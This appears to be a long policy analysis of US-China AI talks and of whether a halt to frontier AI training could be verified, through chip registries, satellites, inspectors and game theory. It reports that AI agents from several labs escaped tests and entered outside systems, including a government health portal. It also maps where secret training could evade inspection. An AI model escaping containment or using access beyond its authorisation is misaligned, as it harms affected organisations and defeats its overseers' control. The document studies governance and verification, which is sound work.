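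The rest of the comparison fails. China's emissions were roughly flat in 2024 and 2025, and it reached its 2030 target for wind and solar power six years early. Independent analysts calculate that it missed its 2025 target for emissions per unit of economic output, but the United States missed its own target too. US emissions in 2025 were only about a fifth below the 2005 level, and by then Trump had ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

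Paris is also a poor model of a halt. Each country chose its own target, and the targets were not legally binding. China got easy terms because it asked for them and the other governments accepted. An American negotiator could conclude from this that the US should refuse any AI deal that let China keep training until it caught up. But a halt that set the same training limit for both countries would not repeat the bargain that The Dossier criticizes.

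A better example for sceptics is the September 2015 agreement between Xi and Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. Chinese intrusions declined, although the security company FireEye dated the start of the decline to 2014. By late 2018, a senior official at the National Security Agency was saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The deal included no inspections and no agreed penalty for violations.

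Chinese companies' record on AI commitments also gives some reason for doubt. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them by October 2025. Compliance was patchy elsewhere too, so this is weak evidence that Chinese companies are unusually unreliable.

The most useful precedent may be the ozone treaty, because it bound China to a precise duty. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical that destroys ozone, were rising again. Researchers then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were apparently producing the chemical illegally. China's government had signed the ban but had not made all its companies obey it. After outsiders could show what was happening, Beijing tightened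 enforcement, and emissions soon fell sharply. The Dossier points out that AI development emits no gas for a satellite to detect, which is a much better objection to a halt than its account of Paris.

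## What the two governments have agreed so far

China has made few promises to the United States about AI that it could break, and the United States has made few to China. Their talks since 2024 have produced three kinds of commitment. A fourth kind, a promise not to build something, is missing:

| Commitment | What a government has to do | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| To talk | Send officials to exchange views | Geneva talks (May 2024); AI dialogue (September 2026) |
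| To notify | Warn the other government about serious incidents | Incident channel (September 2026) |
| To keep a human in a decision | Leave certain decisions to people, whatever AI it builds | Nuclear statement (November 2024); military understanding (November 2026) |
| To refrain from building | Stop companies or agencies from developing specified systems | None |

Each government could keep every promise it has made and still let its companies train a larger model every month. A halt would require a promise to stop building AI systems or to switch off those already running.

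### A dialogue that stopped and restarted

The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, part of the US nuclear weapons programme, describe the outcomes as modest. When they wrote, in April 2025, the Trump administration had not said whether it would continue the talks.

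When Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) argued that the meeting had helped to bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found that both used the term "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. She thinks the ambiguity suited them both.

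When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced in writing a dialogue on AI to "exchange views on risks and benefits". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. The next exchange is due by November in the American version and in November in the Chinese one.

The governments differed over what to call the technology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and the ministry's own text still used "AI". The name hardly matters, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what both leaders accepted.

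China also described a slightly broader agreement. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), but the White House's passage on the dialogue contains no such pledge. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

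Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads US relations with China, suggested the dialogue could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In November he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

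It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate event. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted the White House's wording as referring to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and neither government appears to have reported a session of technical experts by early December. A conversation between the two presidents would fulfill a promise to exchange views but would not produce a testing method.

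Trump did not present the dialogue as a step towards slowing AI down. On 26 September, the day news outlets reported both governments' accounts, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

### An incident channel that is not yet working

The US administration rejects global rules for AI, but it proposed the incident channel itself. On 20 September, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026). Six days later, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

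The channel is mainly meant to prevent a misunderstanding. Researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Such accidents are no longer rare. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, writes in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* (The Indian Express) that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta have all escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health data portal.

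The channel was not yet operational in mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Until then, the two governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Neither appears to have announced the channel's opening since.

The governments still have to decide what counts as an incident and who will answer a call. Analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese platform instead of Hugging Face, Triolo's threshold would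 have required a warning, but Chan's might not have. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She thinks anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

A government can also only report what it knows. Triolo says that both countries would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. Both are far from having such rules, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The accord that Trump signed with the companies in September does not require such reports either. The US government's AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost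 $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers only one.

China regulates AI more than the United States does but has no equivalent testing centre. Lee and Hedlin note that several Chinese ministries and agencies share responsibility for overseeing AI. An American official with an urgent warning might therefore reach someone with no authority over the laboratory concerned.

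If the victim of the July breach had been a Chinese company, American officials would at first have had nothing to report through the channel, because OpenAI took more than a week to begin stopping its agents. But Beijing could have used the channel to ask whether the intruder was American, and Washington could have contacted the few companies capable of running such agents. Without a channel, Chinese officials might have had to guess whether the National Security Agency was attacking them.

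A government that receives a warning gains no right to have anything shut down. The sender could report that one of its companies' AI agents had escaped and let the company resume testing the next day. But to run the channel well, the two governments need to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and they could use the same definition as the trigger for a joint halt. Each government would also learn more about its own laboratories through reporting rules, and it would need that knowledge to stop them reliably.

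### Keeping humans in military decisions

Joe Biden and Xi made the first such commitment when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that the official Chinese summary echoed this. The leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. The article found no clear sign that further talks or action would follow.

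The statement was a diplomatic advance, since China had long resisted talks on nuclear arms, but neither country gave up much by making it. The United States had already adopted human control of nuclear decisions as policy in 2022, and few leaders would want to give up that control. Both countries can still use AI for other nuclear tasks, such as analysing satellite images for signs of an attack, so a president could decide to use nuclear weapons because of an AI system's false alarm without breaking the promise.

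Two years later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi apparently extended the principle to other military decisions. The main evidence is an interview Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November, the day after the meeting. As quoted by Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*, he described the agreement in several ways. He first said, most broadly, that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

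The first version would cover a drone that chooses its own target, while the others might allow this if a person had approved the operation. None specifies how much the person has to do. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of 50 targets is involved but probably has little control.

VOA reported that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on military decisions. It reports that Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xi has often said the same about AI in general.

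The leaders did publish a joint text that day, a "peace declaration" with Russian President Vladimir Putin. All three reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Although Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not binding, it still left out the understanding on military AI. That may be because Putin would also have had to agree to it, but Trump and Xi could have issued a separate statement, as Biden and Xi effectively did with their matching accounts in 2024.

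Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi considered some minimal AI safeguards a good thing, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. When a reporter asked what these would be, he replied that the two leaders had not discussed definitions.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents, and the United States has similar ambitions. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The version of the agreement that covers only major operations does not require either country to abandon these plans.

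This understanding comes closer to restricting AI itself than anything else the two countries have agreed, because it rules out one use of a finished system. But an army could still build a fully autonomous system, test it and keep it ready in case its government changes its mind. The understanding also does not restrict civilian developers.

### What neither government has promised

Trump came closest to a broader commitment in remarks to Fox News after the summit. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. Frudd reports that he was open to reasonable rules, "but not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Requiring companies to test models and report accidents could meet that condition, but a halt to large training runs probably could not, because investors value AI companies partly on the expectation of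 better models.

Bessent made clear that the military understanding would not restrain AI development. When CNBC asked how the United States could agree with China to limit military AI and still win the race, he treated the two as separate and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." He also argued that Chinese models were dangerous and that stronger American models were the best defence against them. On that view, any new danger from Chinese AI is a reason for American companies to develop faster. The administration tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the summit.

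### Whether small steps lead to a larger deal

Supporters of these modest agreements think rivals have to get used to dealing with each other before they can agree on anything difficult. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency happens. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said in September that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' personal relationship.

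Reddy describes how such contacts could produce more concrete agreements on how to test whether a model has dangerous hacking abilities, how to check that a test environment is secure, and which incidents to report. Negotiators of a halt would need much of this. But Reddy does not expect it to lead to limits on how capable AI may become. He thinks each country fears that restraint would help the other, so incident notification may be the most they can agree on.

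Several American analysts also doubt that the two governments can agree to much more. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the limit of what the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. He still considers the dialogue useful for building confidence. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI as a source of power makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Chan calls an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He adds that Trump feels free to approve talks because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead, which suggests that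 he might be less willing to talk if China caught up.

Trump can announce "joint guardrails" and Xi can say that AI must stay under human control, and both can look responsible while their companies continue as before. The danger is that voters and legislators believe the two leaders have dealt with the problem and stop pressing them. A harsher view is that these small steps replace a larger deal. Bessent's insistence that the military understanding has nothing to do with competition fits that view well, but it is less realistic because neither government had offered a halt for these agreements to replace.

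The record is only weak evidence that talks lead to restraint. The Geneva talks came six months before the nuclear statement, but BusinessLIVE reported that they were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions. The official dialogue lapsed after a change of president in Washington. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and on a partial nuclear test ban less than two months later, but they had been negotiating about tests since 1958 and did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972. AI companies release new models every few months, so a similar delay would make an agreement on today's systems useless.

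The incident channel is a fairly clear test of these views. To make it work, the governments would have to define a serious incident, require their companies to report one, and put technical staff at both ends. If they do this in the next few months, they will have built some of what a halt would require, whether or not they intend to use it. Trump and Xi have another chance to settle the details when they meet at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December. It will be hard to call the channel a step towards a larger agreement if Bessent and He are still handling AI emergencies through personal contact a year from now.

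## Whether each side could check that the other had stopped

Experts can test one part of the sceptical argument, David Sacks's claim that the United States "can't verify" a deal. The claim also matters to officials who have not ruled out a deal. Vice President Vance once said he didn't know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too, as quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

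Whether the United States could find out what China was doing depends on what the two countries had agreed to stop. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors have to confirm both that a country's declared data centres are doing only what it says and that it has no large secret ones. With enough access, inspectors can solve most of the problem at declared sites. Secret sites are harder because inspectors have to find them first.

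### Counting chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Chips are easy to move, but they come from very few places. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of them. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory, follow it through packaging and shipping, and confirm that it reaches a declared data centre.

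Each country would also keep a registry of its existing chips. Inspectors would visit data centres, compare a random sample of chips with the registry, and leave cameras to show whether anyone moved the chips. The sample can be small, because if 1% of the entries in a large registry are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Scher and Thiergart think a registry could be running within a year. This is one of the less intrusive methods, since inspectors would learn how much computing power a company has but nothing about its models.

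Chips already sold are the weak point in verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from an estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to particular owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, though the missing chips are probably scattered among many owners. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for old ones only once, when the agreement began.

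Chips could eventually report their own location. A server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years and describes the software version as nearly ready. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives location tracking through secure hardware its lowest readiness grade. The timing is simple, but each chip needs a secret key to prove its identity, and nobody has shown that today's chips can protect that key from a government that possesses them.

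### Finding large data centres

Countries can look for each other's data centres by satellite without permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. This is a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But smaller sites do look more ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

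Electricity records can help identify data centres, which use a lot of power at a steady rate. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though it probably misses some in China. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar power use, but intelligence agencies could still work through a list of all these sites. At 0.1 megawatts, data centres would be harder to pick out, because there are 10,000 to 30,000 of them and millions of other businesses with similar demand. The records are also only as reliable as the utility that supplies them, and the Chinese state owns the country's main grid companies.

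Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out that a government was hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 10,000 would need about three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in the MIRI draft treaty, and more than nine months to reach 10²⁶. A site with 100,000 could reach 10²⁶ in a month. Satellites would therefore make a secret frontier project harder, but an agreement could not rely on them alone.

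### Why a complete stop is easier to check

A data centre can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same from outside in both cases. An inspector needs to learn something about the work itself to tell the two apart, and the owner has good reasons to keep that work secret.

A data centre that has shut down uses no power for computing, gives off little heat and sends no data. An inspector can disconnect and seal the power supply, read the meter and leave a camera. Scher and Thiergart consider it trivial to check that chips are off. Koopmanschap and Barten would keep full shutdown as a last resort when other checks leave doubt, since an operator can cut power to every chip in a building from one point. Barnett and colleagues give their highest readiness grade to verifying that a chip factory has shut down, which satellite images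 and electricity use can show.

A full shutdown also cuts off hospitals, businesses and everyone else who uses the models running there, so Scher and Thiergart would reserve it for emergencies and short transitions. The more AI use an agreement allows, the more its inspectors have to know. Two governments could verify a two-week emergency stop at known sites with today's equipment, but verifying a ten-year ban on training that left chatbots running would require much more. IFP warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

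### Checking what chips compute

Researchers have proposed several ways to restrict training while leaving other uses alone:

| Method | What inspectors observe | What it could show | Readiness | What the owner reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity measurements | Power use, network load and chip activity | Whether the work resembles training | Works with cooperative operators | Little |
| Connection limits | Cables and network equipment | That chips cannot combine for a large run | Possible with small changes to existing equipment | The layout of the site |
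| Traffic recording | Data entering and leaving a cluster | Whether activity matches the owner's records | Research stage | Depends on how securely inspectors analyse the records |
| Repeating samples of work | Code, data and results | That the declared work really took place | Small pilots | Some of its most valuable secrets, inside a secure facility |
| Meters in or beside chips | Operations performed | The total computation used | Years away | Little, if both sides trust the meter |

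Activity measurements are the least reliable. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but in those tests the operator was not trying to mislead it. Even if the software were as accurate in a real inspection, and had the same error rate for training and other jobs, it would wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 jobs that were not AI training. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detection based on power use alone.

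Limiting the connections between chips is more promising in the short term. Large training runs need many chips to exchange data quickly, while answering text questions requires much less data exchange. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A group of 128 H100s would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself. Inspectors would not have to see code, but they would need regular access to the building. The limits could interfere with legitimate work on images and video, and new training methods might need less communication between chips.

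Another approach resembles financial auditing. The owner keeps a log of every job, and inspectors repeat samples in a separate data centre that both governments trust. If the results match, those chips were doing the declared work. The inspectors then check whether the time they can't account for is enough for a banned run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million hours available in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out such a run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for more than 99%. A low training limit therefore makes auditing harder and secret sites more useful.

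Meters could replace much of this work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure processor placed beside existing chips, inside a case that reacts to tampering, would take one or two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. Building meters into new chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough new chips were in use. Both governments would also have to trust the design and manufacture of every device, which may be harder to achieve than a working device.

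### Inspectors inside the laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for any of this technology, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read code, messages and experiment logs, question employees and examine the hardware, but not change anything. Companies already keep many of these records for their own use. With AI tools to search them, inspectors could probably enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI agents start training runs by themselves.

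IFP largely agrees about what is possible now, saying that an agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. The disagreement is about whether governments would accept this. AI Frontiers argues that companies would lose little from inspections, because foreign governments can already steal their secrets. But theft is slow and incomplete, while an inspector with full access could learn exactly which methods work. Some American companies also work for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, and the National Security Agency seems very unlikely to let Chinese officials read the records of that work.

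*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes that inspectors use AI to review a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect more of the company's secrets. The two governments would first have to agree on an AI system that neither could manipulate and that would not itself try to sabotage the checks.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal a project that satellites miss. Building a frontier model takes researchers, engineers, managers and data centre staff, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and interviews among the most readily available methods, but can't say how well they would work. If each person on a secret project had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20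 people would have an 18% chance. A government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower.

Money and protection could make whistleblowing more likely. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum would matter especially in China, where exposing a secret state project could lead to a long prison sentence.

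The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviews by allowing inspectors to question staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect the researcher from foreign pressure, but few people would expose their government while one of its officials was listening. Lie detectors would not solve the problem, because scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

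Interviews and whistleblowers are also among the few ways to check a ban on research. A study of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the advances. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Inspectors would be more likely to notice someone trying to use the results, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones and so need testing at scale.

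### What could stay hidden

The most obvious gap in verification is chips that no registry covers, including smuggled ones whose owners may have hidden them even from their own government.

A company can also rent chips in another country. If a Chinese developer used a data centre in Malaysia, an inspector in China would find nothing. Cloud providers already record who rents which chips and for how long, so an agreement could require them to share these records. Ansari points out that each provider sees only its own part of a customer's activity. The countries hosting the data centres would therefore have to join the agreement, or at least let inspectors combine the providers' records.

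Developers are also getting better at training a model across several sites, and inspecting only the largest data centres would become less useful as these methods improve. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents and ordinary internet connections, though these models are less than 1% of the size of Kimi K3.

More efficient training makes every other gap in verification worse. If training methods improve sixfold a year, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 280 in two years. A secret project that satellite images would usually reveal today could then fit in a building small enough to usually escape detection. A ban on research would slow these improvements, but inspectors are less able to check that than any other part of a halt.

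A secret government project would be the hardest to detect. The government could choose trusted staff, use a military site and refuse inspections there on security grounds. As AI takes over more of the research, the project would also need fewer people who might expose it. It would still need chips, and a million untraced chips is only about 5% of the world's total. To be sure of secretly matching today's largest companies, a government would probably have to start hiding chips before the agreement took effect.

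### Anthropic's conditions and a sceptical reply

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that this would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others. The laboratories would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

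Favaro and Clark were not confident that anyone could meet these conditions soon. They wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that the necessary equipment has many other uses, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. Verification systems for other agreements, such as the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, relied on infrastructure and trust that took decades to develop, and they wrote that "we don't have that long".

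A training run is harder to see than a missile silo, but a data centre with 100,000 chips is, like a silo, hard to hide. In 2021, American researchers used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 new missile silos in a Chinese desert.

Two weeks later, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that takes no institutional positions, published a response by Gordon Goldstein, a writer on technology and security. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, supports the warning but thinks Anthropic understated how hard a pause would be. He lists five obstacles:

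- Governments have too little time to build a verification system.
- Past arms control is a poor model for AI.
- Verification would have to cover everyone in the global race.
- A pause would need the cooperation of chip designers and manufacturers.
- China is unlikely to take part.

Goldstein credits Anthropic with acknowledging all of these except China, which its essay never mentions by name. The criticism is fair, because the phrase "multiple countries" obscures the most difficult part of the problem. He suspects that Beijing's interest in safeguards is mainly meant to reduce the American lead. That motive bears on whether China would sign, but it wouldn't stop American inspectors from verifying an agreement by counting Chinese chips.

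His point about chipmakers partly favours a halt. Inspectors would need those companies' help, but they can hope to track new chips only because so few companies make them. His demand that verification cover everyone is too broad, because a university with 50 chips can't build a frontier model today. Inspectors will have to watch smaller organisations as efficiency rises, though.

### The lessons of START

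The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, placed American inspectors permanently outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah. The inspectors checked vehicles and containers large enough to carry the missiles covered by the treaty. Both countries also exchanged data on their forces and inspected each other's bases. By the time START expired in 2009, the two sides had carried out more than 1,000 inspections.

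New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered so that inspectors couldn't learn from their design how to build a better weapon.

Much of this could work for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite START's factory monitoring as a model for watching what enters and leaves a data centre. Chips can have identification numbers, and governments can exchange lists of chips and inspect a sample. The nuclear treaties also forbade each country to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of verification, and an AI agreement could copy that rule almost word for word.

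New START limited each country to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, while there are about 20 million advanced AI chips. Inspectors would visit data centres rather than individual chips, so the number of large sites is manageable, but each holds far more objects that someone could move. Private companies own most of the chips and use them for ordinary business. Counting missiles gives inspectors most of the information they need because a missile has one purpose, but counting chips doesn't show what programs they are running. No simple cover can hide a model's design while showing how much computation went into it.

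The later history of New START shows that countries can quickly lose access to each other's sites when political relations collapse, even when the inspection methods have worked. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

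After inspections stopped, American officials still had satellites and other intelligence, and they concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2022. Such judgements are useful because missile forces change slowly. A large data centre can complete a banned training run within hours, so a few weeks without inspectors could matter much more. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by requiring a country to switch off a site whenever inspectors lost access to it. The other side could then use satellites to check for heat and other signs of activity.

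The United States and China would also start with less experience of inspecting each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had when START began. American and Soviet inspectors had been working in each other's countries since 1988 under the intermediate-range missile treaty. China has accepted international chemical weapons inspections, but it has never had a nuclear inspection agreement with the United States.

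### How much certainty is possible

The evidence supports roughly these levels of confidence:

| Claim to check | Now, with full access | After several years of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| A declared data centre is off | Very high | Very high |
| A leading chip factory has stopped | High | High |
| A known laboratory is not training a large model | Fairly high, if inspectors can read its code and logs | High, with less access to secrets |
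| No hidden site has several hundred thousand chips | Fairly high | High |
| No hidden site has about 10,000 chips | Low | Moderate, if chip tracking starts early |
| No small group is improving training methods | Very low | Low |

Sacks is therefore wrong if he means that the United States could verify nothing, because it could check an emergency shutdown of China's known data centres within weeks of gaining access. He has a much better case against a long halt to training, especially one with a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, because a fairly small secret site could break it. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That is plausible for known developers whose governments let inspectors in, but audits can't cover undiscovered projects.

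Preparation should begin with the chip registry, because companies add untracked chips every month. Governments would also have to train inspectors, set up secure ways for people to report violations, and have their intelligence agencies map the other side's large data centres. None of this needs new technology, and most of it would be useful for export controls or domestic security even if no agreement followed.

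The technical work needs more people and much more testing. IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. IFP proposes that government, companies and charities form a consortium to build test clusters, which would cost tens of millions of dollars at most. Teams would install verification equipment, make mock agreements, and win prizes for breaking them without getting caught or for catching others who broke them. The consortium would then build a complete data centre using the methods that held up in these tests.

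Two companies have started work on verification equipment. Amodo, an engineering company, is building a system that repeats computations on one rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing runs a test cluster where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in presenting verification as achievable, so the published failures will be more informative than the companies' forecasts. Even if the equipment works on a few racks, it would still have to work at a site with 100,000 chips.

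The United States and China could also test verification methods together before agreeing to halt anything. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of verifying a limit on their size. The US Senate approved the treaty setting that limit in 1990, 16 years after the two countries had signed it. A similar test for AI could use one small cluster in each country, running only public models. Engineers from each side would try to detect the kinds of training a halt would ban on the other's machines, and neither government would have to reveal secrets or stop any company's work.

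## What could make both sides sign

How reliable inspectors would have to be depends on how much each government thinks it could gain by cheating. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this easier to work out. Suppose that the United States and China can each either halt or race, and that these illustrative numbers measure how good each outcome is for them:

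| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US halts | 3 each | US 0, China 4 |
| The US races | US 4, China 0 | 1 each |

If China halts, the United States gets 3 by halting and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by halting and 1 by racing. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both halted. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, described AI companies similarly, saying "They all want others to slow down while they keep running", a remark that Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China Before It Closes* (2026) took from China's Global Times.

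### How detection changes the game

Suppose both countries have agreed to halt, and inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a country that cheats. If they catch it, the other country goes back to racing and both get 1. If they don't, the country that cheated gets 4. A country that cheats therefore gets 4 − 3*p* on average. A country that keeps the agreement gets 3, so keeping it is the better choice when *p* exceeds one third.

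That is a modest standard, but it rises with the size of the prize. If racing alone were worth 10, cheating would be worth an average of 10 − 9*p*, and inspectors would have to catch more than seven cheats in nine. Trump's slogan "whoever wins AI, wins" implies a very large prize. The calculation also assumes that inspectors catch cheats before they gain anything. If inspectors find a secret project after it has succeeded, resuming the race may be useless.

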